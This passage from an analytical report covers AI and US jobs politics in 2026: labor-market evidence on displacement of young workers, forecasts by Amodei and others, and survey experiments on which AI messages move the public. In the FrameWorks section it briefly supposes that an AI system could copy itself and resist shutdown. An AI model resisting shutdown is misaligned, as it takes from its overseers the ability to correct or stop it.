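The election is also weak evidence about AI in general, because Republicans would probably have lost ground even if no data centers had been built. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump's approval on the economy was 32 percent in the summer, compared with 50 percent before the 2018 midterms, according to PBS News' *Trump keeps heralding an economic boom*.

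Some Republicans nevertheless blamed the party's message. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer called on Republicans to write the September accord into law. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) presents this as the way to win the issue by 2028. His proposal falls between Trump's position and Hawley's, since the law would bind the companies, but only to terms they had already accepted. It would address the fear of dangerous AI but not the fear of layoffs, to which the administration still responds that AI will augment workers.

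Democrats will control the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Hawley will no longer chair hearings like the one in September, though he may find more votes for his bills. Trump can veto any of them, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so supporters would need many Republicans to break with the president.

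## What labor-market data show and what false alarms cost

By late 2026, the forecasts of mass unemployment that campaigners quote had not come true. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. But young people were finding fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. If listeners think they have heard a false alarm, they may ignore later warnings about AI from anyone.

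### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

The best-known forecast appeared on May 28, 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Dario Amodei believed AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs." In the reporters' summary, he also thought unemployment might "spike" to between 10 and 20 percent "in the next one to five years." Amodei himself described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs."

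An unemployment rate of 10 percent in November 2026 would have meant 17 million unemployed people, and 20 percent would have meant 34 million. The actual number was 6.9 million. However, Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so most of its period is still to come. He also gave no probability, and because he said only what AI could do, no outcome would strictly prove him wrong.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans" and might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. In May he was calmer, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent grows to fill the worker's day and she produces ten times as much. In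 June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Lichtenberg reports no new numbers or dates for any of these statements, so it is unclear whether Amodei still expects unemployment of 10 to 20 percent.

Economists working with Amodei's company, Anthropic, modeled three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches almost 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Even that is near the bottom of Amodei's range. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who co-wrote the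 paper, stresses that none of the paths is "predetermined."

The company nevertheless plans for high unemployment. Gizmodo reports that its June 2026 proposals include expanded unemployment insurance if the rate reaches 10 percent and possibly a basic income if it goes far higher. According to Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), all of this depends on seeing disruption as it develops, which has proved difficult.

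### How economists look for displacement

Employers that stop hiring rarely announce why, so economists infer displacement by comparing occupations. They start by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI. Suppose an insurance clerk has ten equally important tasks. A language model could halve the time that four of them take, and could do the same for two more with extra software. A widely used scoring method counts the first four tasks fully and the other two by half, so the clerk's score is (4 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5. A roofer's score would be close to zero.

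Such scores measure what AI could do, but employers may not be using it that way. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) therefore proposed "observed exposure," which combines the theoretical score with records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude, and gives extra weight to uses in which the model does the whole task. An occupation gets a low score if AI could transform it but hardly anyone in it has adopted AI.

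Once economists have scores for how exposed occupations are to AI, they can use payroll records that include workers' ages to check whether exposed occupations are losing workers. They can also check whether unemployment is rising faster among people from those occupations, or count the layoffs that employers attribute to AI.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of losses comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, divided them into five groups and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

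Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 young workers in them would have become 110. Instead there were 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. The same measure showed a shortfall of 15 percent in data through July 2025, so the gap has widened. Older workers show no comparable gap.

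About half of the 19 percent shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost. The comparison may also count some people twice. A graduate who gives up on programming and becomes a surveyor lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one. The number of young people out of work because of AI could therefore be much smaller than the gap suggests.

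The details of the decline do look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to complement their own work. Employment of young workers declined in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

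Other researchers have found similar patterns. The updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations whose exposure rose most as models improved, and grew by 3 percent in the quarter whose exposure rose least. In the first group of occupations, the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 percent. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites studies that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

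Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap they describe in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and they note several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of it appeared before people used generative AI widely. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

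The study's headline figure has also changed. Earlier versions emphasized estimates that adjusted for each firm's overall fortunes, which showed a decline of 13 percent and later 16 percent. After improvements to the data, those estimates became more sensitive to technical choices, and the new figure of 19 percent is not adjusted in this way. It is more transparent, but it is a weaker test of whether AI or trouble at particular firms caused the decline.

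Education could be an alternative explanation for the losses or part of how AI has its effect. If employers had hired too many graduates, the losses should fall mainly on graduates. The second study found a steeper decline among people without degrees, which counts against overhiring as the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

### Little change in the economy as a whole

The best argument against alarm also comes from the ADP data. Total employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

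Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the riskiest occupations would be shrinking. They found that the distribution of workers across occupations was broadly stable. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) concluded that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the change began before AI was in wide use. The lab's October 14, 2026 update again found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

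McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July by comparing unemployment rates. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had fared no worse than other workers. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, "at least not because of AI." His forecast is easier to check than Amodei's because it has a definite date and he said what would count against it. According to *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, that evidence would include unemployment rising in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, or human expertise losing value when people work with AI agents.

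Economists Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish firms and found no significant effect of AI on wages or hours, according to a business guide by Digital Applied (2026). Their data cover 2023 and 2024, before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

Employment can fall among young workers and stay stable overall because the affected group is small. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 workers are under 26 and in exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that group is about 8 jobs, less than 1 percent of the total, and ordinary growth elsewhere could easily hide it. The strongest claim campaigners can support with the data is that young people are having trouble getting started in certain occupations.

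The official figures for November 2026 look good at first. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives them alongside those for a year earlier.

| Measure | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate, college graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Employed people | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
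| People neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |

Unemployment fell even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The administration can cite the falling rate as evidence that AI is harmless, but the rate would also fall if discouraged graduates stopped applying for jobs. The figure for graduates leaves out everyone under 25, the age group in which the problem appears in the ADP data.

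An aging population also reduces the number of people in work, so economists often look at people of prime working age, 25 to 54. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that 80.7 percent of them were employed, the same as in October. PolitiFact reported the same rate for February. That stability is evidence against widespread displacement in this age group. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but Berger, a labor economist, considers this ordinary monthly noise and thinks the labor force is probably not shrinking yet.

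### How slow hiring hides displacement

Employers can replace people with AI for years without laying anyone off. If a company has 100 clerks, 2 percent of the remaining clerks quit each month, and it hires no replacements, it will have about 78 clerks after a year. Nobody will have filed for unemployment benefits, and layoff counts won't include the people who would have filled the 22 empty posts. People looking for a first job generally can't claim benefits either.

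Record-low benefit claims are weaker evidence against AI job loss than they seem. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that new claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which economists at Goldman Sachs called the lowest level in the history of the series. Employers laid off only 1 percent of workers in September, but they hired at a rate of just 3.4 percent. This combination fits the prediction in *Behind the Curtain* that companies would first stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace existing workers. It also fits an economy in which employers are cautious for reasons unrelated to AI.

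The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, have tried to count the people whom companies never hired. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the two groups estimate the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The second comparison is better evidence, because the first assumes that a trend from before the pandemic would have continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

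Interest rates are the most serious rival explanation. They rose sharply in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing hurts technology companies that were hiring on the promise of future profits. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) bases its objection to the AI explanation on timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers' position in exposed jobs had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline was not just a correction. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they conclude that rates poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

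McCrory points to a broader slowdown. Since 2022, he says, the United States has had its largest recorded cooling of the job market without a recession, and when few people are hiring or leaving, those without experience suffer first. He also notes that job postings for software engineers have been recovering since May 2025. His account explains why young people in general would struggle, but it is less convincing on why those in exposed occupations would do worse than others their age.

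By November there were hints of a wider effect. Wilkins (2026) reports in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* that Goldman found unemployment rising with AI exposure in industries outside technology, including finance and telecommunications. Independent analyst Eric Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in the three sectors that use AI most had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent a year since 2022. But productivity is output per hour of work, so it also rises when a firm cuts staff and produces the same amount. Wilkins adds that the evidence is specific to the United States, so it could reflect American conditions more than AI.

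Goldman's economists don't expect to know whether AI will cause widespread layoffs until there is a recession. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition, mostly when the economy is weak. The bank forecasts no recession in 2027. If Goldman is right, campaigners who predict layoffs will look wrong for at least another year, and evidence for their case will emerge when governments are also dealing with a recession.

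### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. In November employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October. Cuts attributed to AI total 142,393 so far in 2026, which is 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

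These numbers are small compared with the whole labor market. They amount to about 13,000 cuts a month, under 1 percent of the roughly 1.6 million layoffs American employers make. Challenger also counts planned cuts, some of which take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The jump from one month to the next may therefore reflect a few large announcements. The change in which companies make them could be more important. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

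Announced job cuts of all kinds are down 41 percent from 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so the drop is weak evidence that the threat of AI job loss is fading. Announced government cuts fell 92 percent to 23,794, which implies that they were close to 300,000 in the same months of 2025. That decline accounts for more than half of the total drop.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable because companies may overstate or understate the role of AI. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, which critics call AI washing. Others that are replacing people with AI may avoid mentioning it because customers and unions would be angry. According to the news digest Briefly, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 during a push into AI, and said it was reducing bureaucracy.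 Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether AI was the reason.

In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (October 2026), specialists at Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast suggest testing a company's claim about AI layoffs by whether it names the work that AI changes. If an insurer says software now reads the medical bills that 200 people used to read, someone can check the claim. A press release about "an AI-first future" doesn't help anyone count AI layoffs. A Senate bill would require employers to report their AI layoffs to the government, but that requirement alone wouldn't make the stated reasons true.

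### What a missed forecast costs the warner

How much trust a warner should lose when the predicted job losses fail to appear depends on how confidently he predicted them. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the warner is reliable. She sees an 80 percent chance of visible job losses if he is reliable and a 40 percent chance if he is not, since jobs can disappear for other reasons.

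Of 100 warners like this one, 60 would be reliable and 40 would not. No losses would appear for 12 of the reliable ones (20 percent of 60) and 24 of the unreliable ones (60 percent of 40). If the listener sees no losses, her warner is one of those 36, of whom 12 are reliable, so her trust falls from 60 to 33 percent.

Now suppose that the warner hedged, so that a listener expects losses with probability 0.5 if he is reliable and 0.4 if he is not. Out of 100 such warners, 60 of them reliable, no losses appear for 30 of the reliable ones and 24 of the others. Since 30 out of 54 is 56 percent, her confidence that he is reliable falls only from 60 percent to 56 percent when no losses appear.

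| Warning | Trust beforehand | Trust if no losses appear | Trust if losses appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 33% | 75% |
| Hedged | 60% | 56% | 65% |

The bold warner gains more trust if he turns out to be right, so hedging is not always the better choice. The listener's trust after either warning averages exactly 60 percent when each outcome is weighted by how likely she thinks it is. A warner should therefore expect to gain trust from a bold warning only if he has good reason to think job losses are more likely than his listeners believe. Someone who exaggerates to get attention should expect to lose trust.

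How much trust a listener should lose also depends on the forecast's dates. Suppose the bold forecast covers one to five years, like Amodei's, and that losses are equally likely to begin at any time in that period. By early December 2026, about one-eighth of the period had passed, so a reliable warner would have had only a 10 percent chance of being proved right, and an unreliable one 5 percent. If the losses had not begun by then, the listener's trust should fall from 60 to about 59 percent. Someone who remembers the number but forgets the dates will judge the warner far more harshly.

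Lichtenberg reports that on November 9 the political writer Richard Hanania compared Amodei's forecast with the economic data and wrote that "you have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point." Hanania can reasonably ask for signs of progress, since unemployment would have to rise a long way to reach 10 percent by 2030. But the forecast has more than three years left, and it might be wrong about timing and right about direction.

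### Whether dates persuade anyone

A campaigner might accept the risk of naming a date if dates made people pay attention. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 in a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about worry and policy.

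The forecast dates made little difference. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an announcement from Menon's university, UC Merced, reading any of the forecasts modestly increased concern, but only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Support for retraining, a basic income and other responses barely changed. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than imminent disruption.

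That explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not test whether people believed the forecasts. A significant result for only one date doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. With about 610 people in each group, the study could miss differences of a few percentage points. According to the announcement, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the result for 2060.

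The study still gives campaigners a reason not to name early dates. If a forecast of 2026 worries people no more than one of 2060, a campaigner gains little from the earlier date and risks being visibly wrong. The evidence is limited because one short text in a survey has much less influence than months of news coverage, and in early 2024 few people had seen AI do a whole job. People who have since watched a colleague's post go unfilled might react differently to the same date.

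### Whether doubt spreads to warnings about catastrophe

No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing a job forecast fail makes people less likely to believe warnings about catastrophe. Menon and Zhang did not ask about catastrophe, and they questioned each person only once, so they could not measure how trust changed after a forecast's date passed. Whether failed forecasts have this effect is therefore a matter of argument.

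A failed forecast of job losses could also weaken warnings about dangerous AI from the same speaker. Amodei warns about both, so people may judge both warnings by his record. Suppose the listener in the earlier example would put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent if she knew the warner was reliable and at 5 percent if she knew he was not. Before the forecast failed, her estimate was 20 percent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5). It falls to about 13 percent after the bold warning fails, or about 19 percent after the hedged one fails. A researcher who has never predicted job losses would not lose credibility this way, unless listeners treat everyone who warns about AI as one group.

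It could also spread through beliefs about AI itself. Hanania made his point to support the idea that AI is a "normal technology," which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025. Someone who sees steady employment and concludes that AI is unimpressive will probably find talk of losing control of it far-fetched.

Hanania's own explanation for the missing layoffs shows why that second inference is weak. He lists reasons a manager might keep staff even after AI can write their reports, including wanting "to have people to boss around" and not wanting to feel like a bad person for firing them. If that is why jobs survive, their survival reflects managers' motives far more than AI's abilities. Similarly, McCrory estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 while unemployment barely moved. Employment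 figures are therefore a poor measure of what AI can do, and a worse one of whether people could stop it.

Most voters will not reason this carefully, and safety advocates who adopt the job-loss message gain its audience but also take on its risks. They can reduce those risks by choosing claims that are already true. The claim that fewer young people are getting hired in the jobs AI does best, for example, does not depend on a recession by 2030. Many union complaints about surveillance and automated firing also describe things employers already do.

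## Which messages about AI people choose

Most of the evidence that talk of jobs moves people more than talk of extinction comes from a message test. The Seismic Foundation, a group that works to mobilize the public on AI risk, ran the test in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity) scored lowest. But the test measured which messages people preferred, and experiments that measured other responses are less encouraging for safety advocates who want to campaign on jobs.

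### How the Seismic test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length so that longer ones would not have an advantage.

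The 1,063 respondents completed a maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) exercise. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Seismic weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Researchers use MaxDiff because ratings are unreliable. When people score messages from one to ten, some give everything an eight and others score everything low. In MaxDiff, each person sees four messages at a time and picks the best and the worst. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. After 15 rounds, each person has made 75 comparisons.

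A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. In the Seismic test, each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 people × 15 rounds × 4 messages ÷ 18). In an invented example, a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score 600 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. People choosing at random would pick each message as best and as worst about 885 times each, for a score of about zero. Chance alone would rarely move a score more than 0.02 to 0.04 from zero, depending on how consistently each person answers, so a score of 0.17 would reflect a real preference.

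### Who preferred what

Jobs ranked first among the six themes, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and living costs made the threat to employment feel immediate. The three messages about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores, so the exact wording mattered least for that theme. Messages on weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling.

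For separate groups, the paper ranks the themes, and its discussion covers age more fully than party:

- People aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.
- People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.
- Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.
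- Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is the only party difference that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss.

The messages that failed in the test were about extinction. Given the last result, a campaigner speaking to Trump voters might do reasonably well with a warning about weapons of mass destruction built with AI. Those weapons are a catastrophic risk too, so the usual summary of the test, that people respond to jobs and not to catastrophe, is too simple.

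### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores are relative. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every round, so the 18 scores always average zero, however inspiring or dull the messages are overall. The test had no control group of people who read nothing, so it can't show whether the jobs messages made anyone more willing to act or the extinction messages made anyone less willing. Seismic also didn't measure respondents' beliefs before and after the test, or contact them later to ask what they had done.

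The ranking also depends on which themes Seismic tested, and jobs might not have come first on a longer list. In the same month, Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes psychology research, recruited 403 people through its own platform to rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the others, which were close together. Seismic had no theme on any of these three. The Clearer Thinking sample was small, but national polls have also found more concern about privacy and misinformation than about jobs.

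Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the average for its whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. If the theme had averaged −0.1, again an invented figure, that message would have scored −0.3. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher too, but the theme did badly with nearly every age group, so wording probably isn't the only problem.

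Members of Seismic's focus groups tended to see retraining as their own duty, which is a problem for campaigners because a person can find a message about layoffs the most compelling of the four and respond by retraining. *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, suggests that people can turn to both retraining and politics. American workers who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI were more likely to plan to retrain, to plan to join a union, and to favor higher taxes and government benefits. These correlations may partly reflect the kind of person who worries. But Golin and Rauh also told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed their preferences on taxes and benefits.

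### Tests with other goals

Organizations that test messages usually favor a particular view. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on communication, wants the public to see AI as a matter of social justice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments. The institute randomly assigned participants in the experiments to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to the questions. Unlike Seismic, it could therefore compare people who had read a message with people who had not.

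All the messages in the surveys were about bias, not job loss, and the institute counted a message as successful if it improved readers' understanding of bias. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful agreed 6.5 percent more than the control group that biased AI systems cause harm. A version that left out the powerful produced a gain of under 2 percent, which could be chance. The published results do not separate Republicans from Democrats. By the institute's account, the last of these surveys ended in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release.

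The FrameWorks Institute sees job fears in nearly the opposite way from Seismic. In its interviews, people often assumed that AI and humanity are opponents. The institute says this assumption feeds the fear that AI will replace workers and can "crowd out" an understanding of how AI repeats human prejudice. It recommends telling people that AI is a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this reassured people who had thought AI might one day take over. The institute regards that as progress because it lets them concentrate on harms they can control.

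A safety campaigner would consider the same result a failure. The reassurance doesn't follow from the definition either, since a system can copy itself and resist shutdown without being aware of anything. The two organizations disagree about which message works, largely because they want to achieve different things with it.

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. They tested five quotations from public figures, varying the order and removing the speakers' names to keep loyalty to a politician from affecting the answers.

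| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral judgment | 60% | Not given |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% | Under 24% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
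| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

The institute says Hawley's quotation had the second-highest net agreement, so its net agreement must exceed Altman's 20 points. The figure for disagreement with Hawley follows from this. His populist quotation beat Sacks's by 9 points, which is the closest these tests come to comparing the populist right with the administration. But it fell short of a majority, and the pope's gentler call for moral judgment, which is hard to disagree with, did far better. The quotations differ in subject, length and tone, so we can't tell how much of Hawley's support came from his concern for workers.

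Toscano and Stone do not break these answers down by party, but they do break down support for policies. They found that Trump and Harris voters both strongly supported regulation, and that 76 percent of voters overall wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The institute had publicly opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, so it had a stake in the results. It tried to word its questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favored the industry.

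Blue Rose Research collected 19,636 responses to 63 messages, or roughly 310 for each, according to a memo from the DCCC, the campaign arm of House Democrats (*Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026*, 2025). For AI, Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and reported that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than any other topic.

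The sample script opens with the disputed 75 percent job-loss figure, then promises a guaranteed job, income protection up to $250,000, free health care premiums and secure housing, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have responded mainly to these promises and little to the warning about jobs. ITIF objects, accurately, that the whole deck exists to find rhetoric that helps Democrats, which limits what anyone can learn from the result. A video that raises support for Democrats may do nothing for a bipartisan safety bill, and could make Republicans less likely to back one.

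### Randomized tests of job messages

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement with a warning that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read nothing.

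In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses as a reason. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Talk of job loss can therefore increase demand for government action, but it was less clear which policies people wanted, because support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements.

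Battiston and colleagues also offered respondents a choice of three petitions, with a link at the end to sign the chosen one on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign, but only about 3 percent (roughly 340 people) did. In the control group, about as many people preferred the pessimistic petition (17 percent) as the balanced one (16 percent). But among those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent chose the pessimistic one. A message that does well in a MaxDiff test may therefore not attract many signatures.

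A low rate is normal because leaving a survey to sign something takes effort, and a movement that persuaded 3 percent of adults to sign would be large. The more discouraging result is that politicizing AI through these statements made people less willing to mobilize overall, as Battiston and colleagues found. Statements that were not pessimistic lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes two further experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read either that AI would replace human labor or that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI. Andreas Raff, one of the researchers, warns that a heavy focus on job losses "can have unintended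 side effects for democracy" (University of Vienna, *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*).

That comparison set bad news against good news, so the gap could have opened because the warning discouraged people, because the promise of new jobs encouraged them, or both. Still, the result fits with Seismic's focus groups. People who hear that AI will take jobs may want protection but doubt that taking part in politics will get it for them. Campaigners could test whether the warning leads to more action when they add a specific demand that others have already won, such as a contract clause or a state law.

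None of these researchers appears to have published separate results for Republicans or union members, the two groups that matter most for an alliance between the populist right and labor. Toscano and Stone ran a randomized experiment that covers Republicans, varying a candidate's party and position. Trump voters in strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who wanted to override state AI laws. But the three positions tested concerned harm to children, state laws and power for data centers, not jobs. The AFL-CIO reported separate results for union households on a comparison between privacy and freedom, which also left out jobs.

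Sample size helps explain the gap. About one American adult in 20 belongs to a union, so an experiment on 1,200 people would include about 60 members, or 30 in each of two groups. The margin of error on the difference between groups that small is about 25 points. Detecting an effect as large as the 6.7 points that Battiston and colleagues found would take at least 430 union members in each group. Even if Republicans make up 40 percent of the sample, the margin for them is still about 9 points. A union could run the test cheaply with its own membership list.

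### Why job messages might do well

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result with ideas from psychology, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested these ideas directly on messages about AI. Each explanation can still be checked against the results of the various tests.

One explanation is personal relevance, since people remember information better when they connect it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Everyone knows what a job is, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Self-interest alone doesn't fit the results, because the jobs messages got their strongest response from people over 65, most of whom have retired, and childless people ranked children second. Respondents seem to have been thinking of their families or of society. But if relevance includes those concerns, it doesn't explain why extinction scored so badly, because extinction would kill their families too.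 The remaining explanation is that people can picture a grandson without work more easily than the end of humanity.

Vivid examples could help people picture the harms of AI. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall a case. Google searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The 2023 statement on extinction had produced only a small rise in searches for "AI extinction." The heuristic fits the success of the messages about children, since focus group members kept returning to cases like Raine's. It fits jobs less well because in October 2025 few Americans could have named someone whom AI had replaced, although many had seen forecasts. Vivid writing did not help by itself. The therapist message told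 a story and did poorly, and for jobs and children, plain statements of risk worked better than storytelling.

The third explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. But some of the messages that did better also involved death, including the one about weapons of mass destruction and the one about children, which brought suicides to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They explain the exception by noting that audiences remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it explains the difference mainly by familiarity rather than the fear of death.

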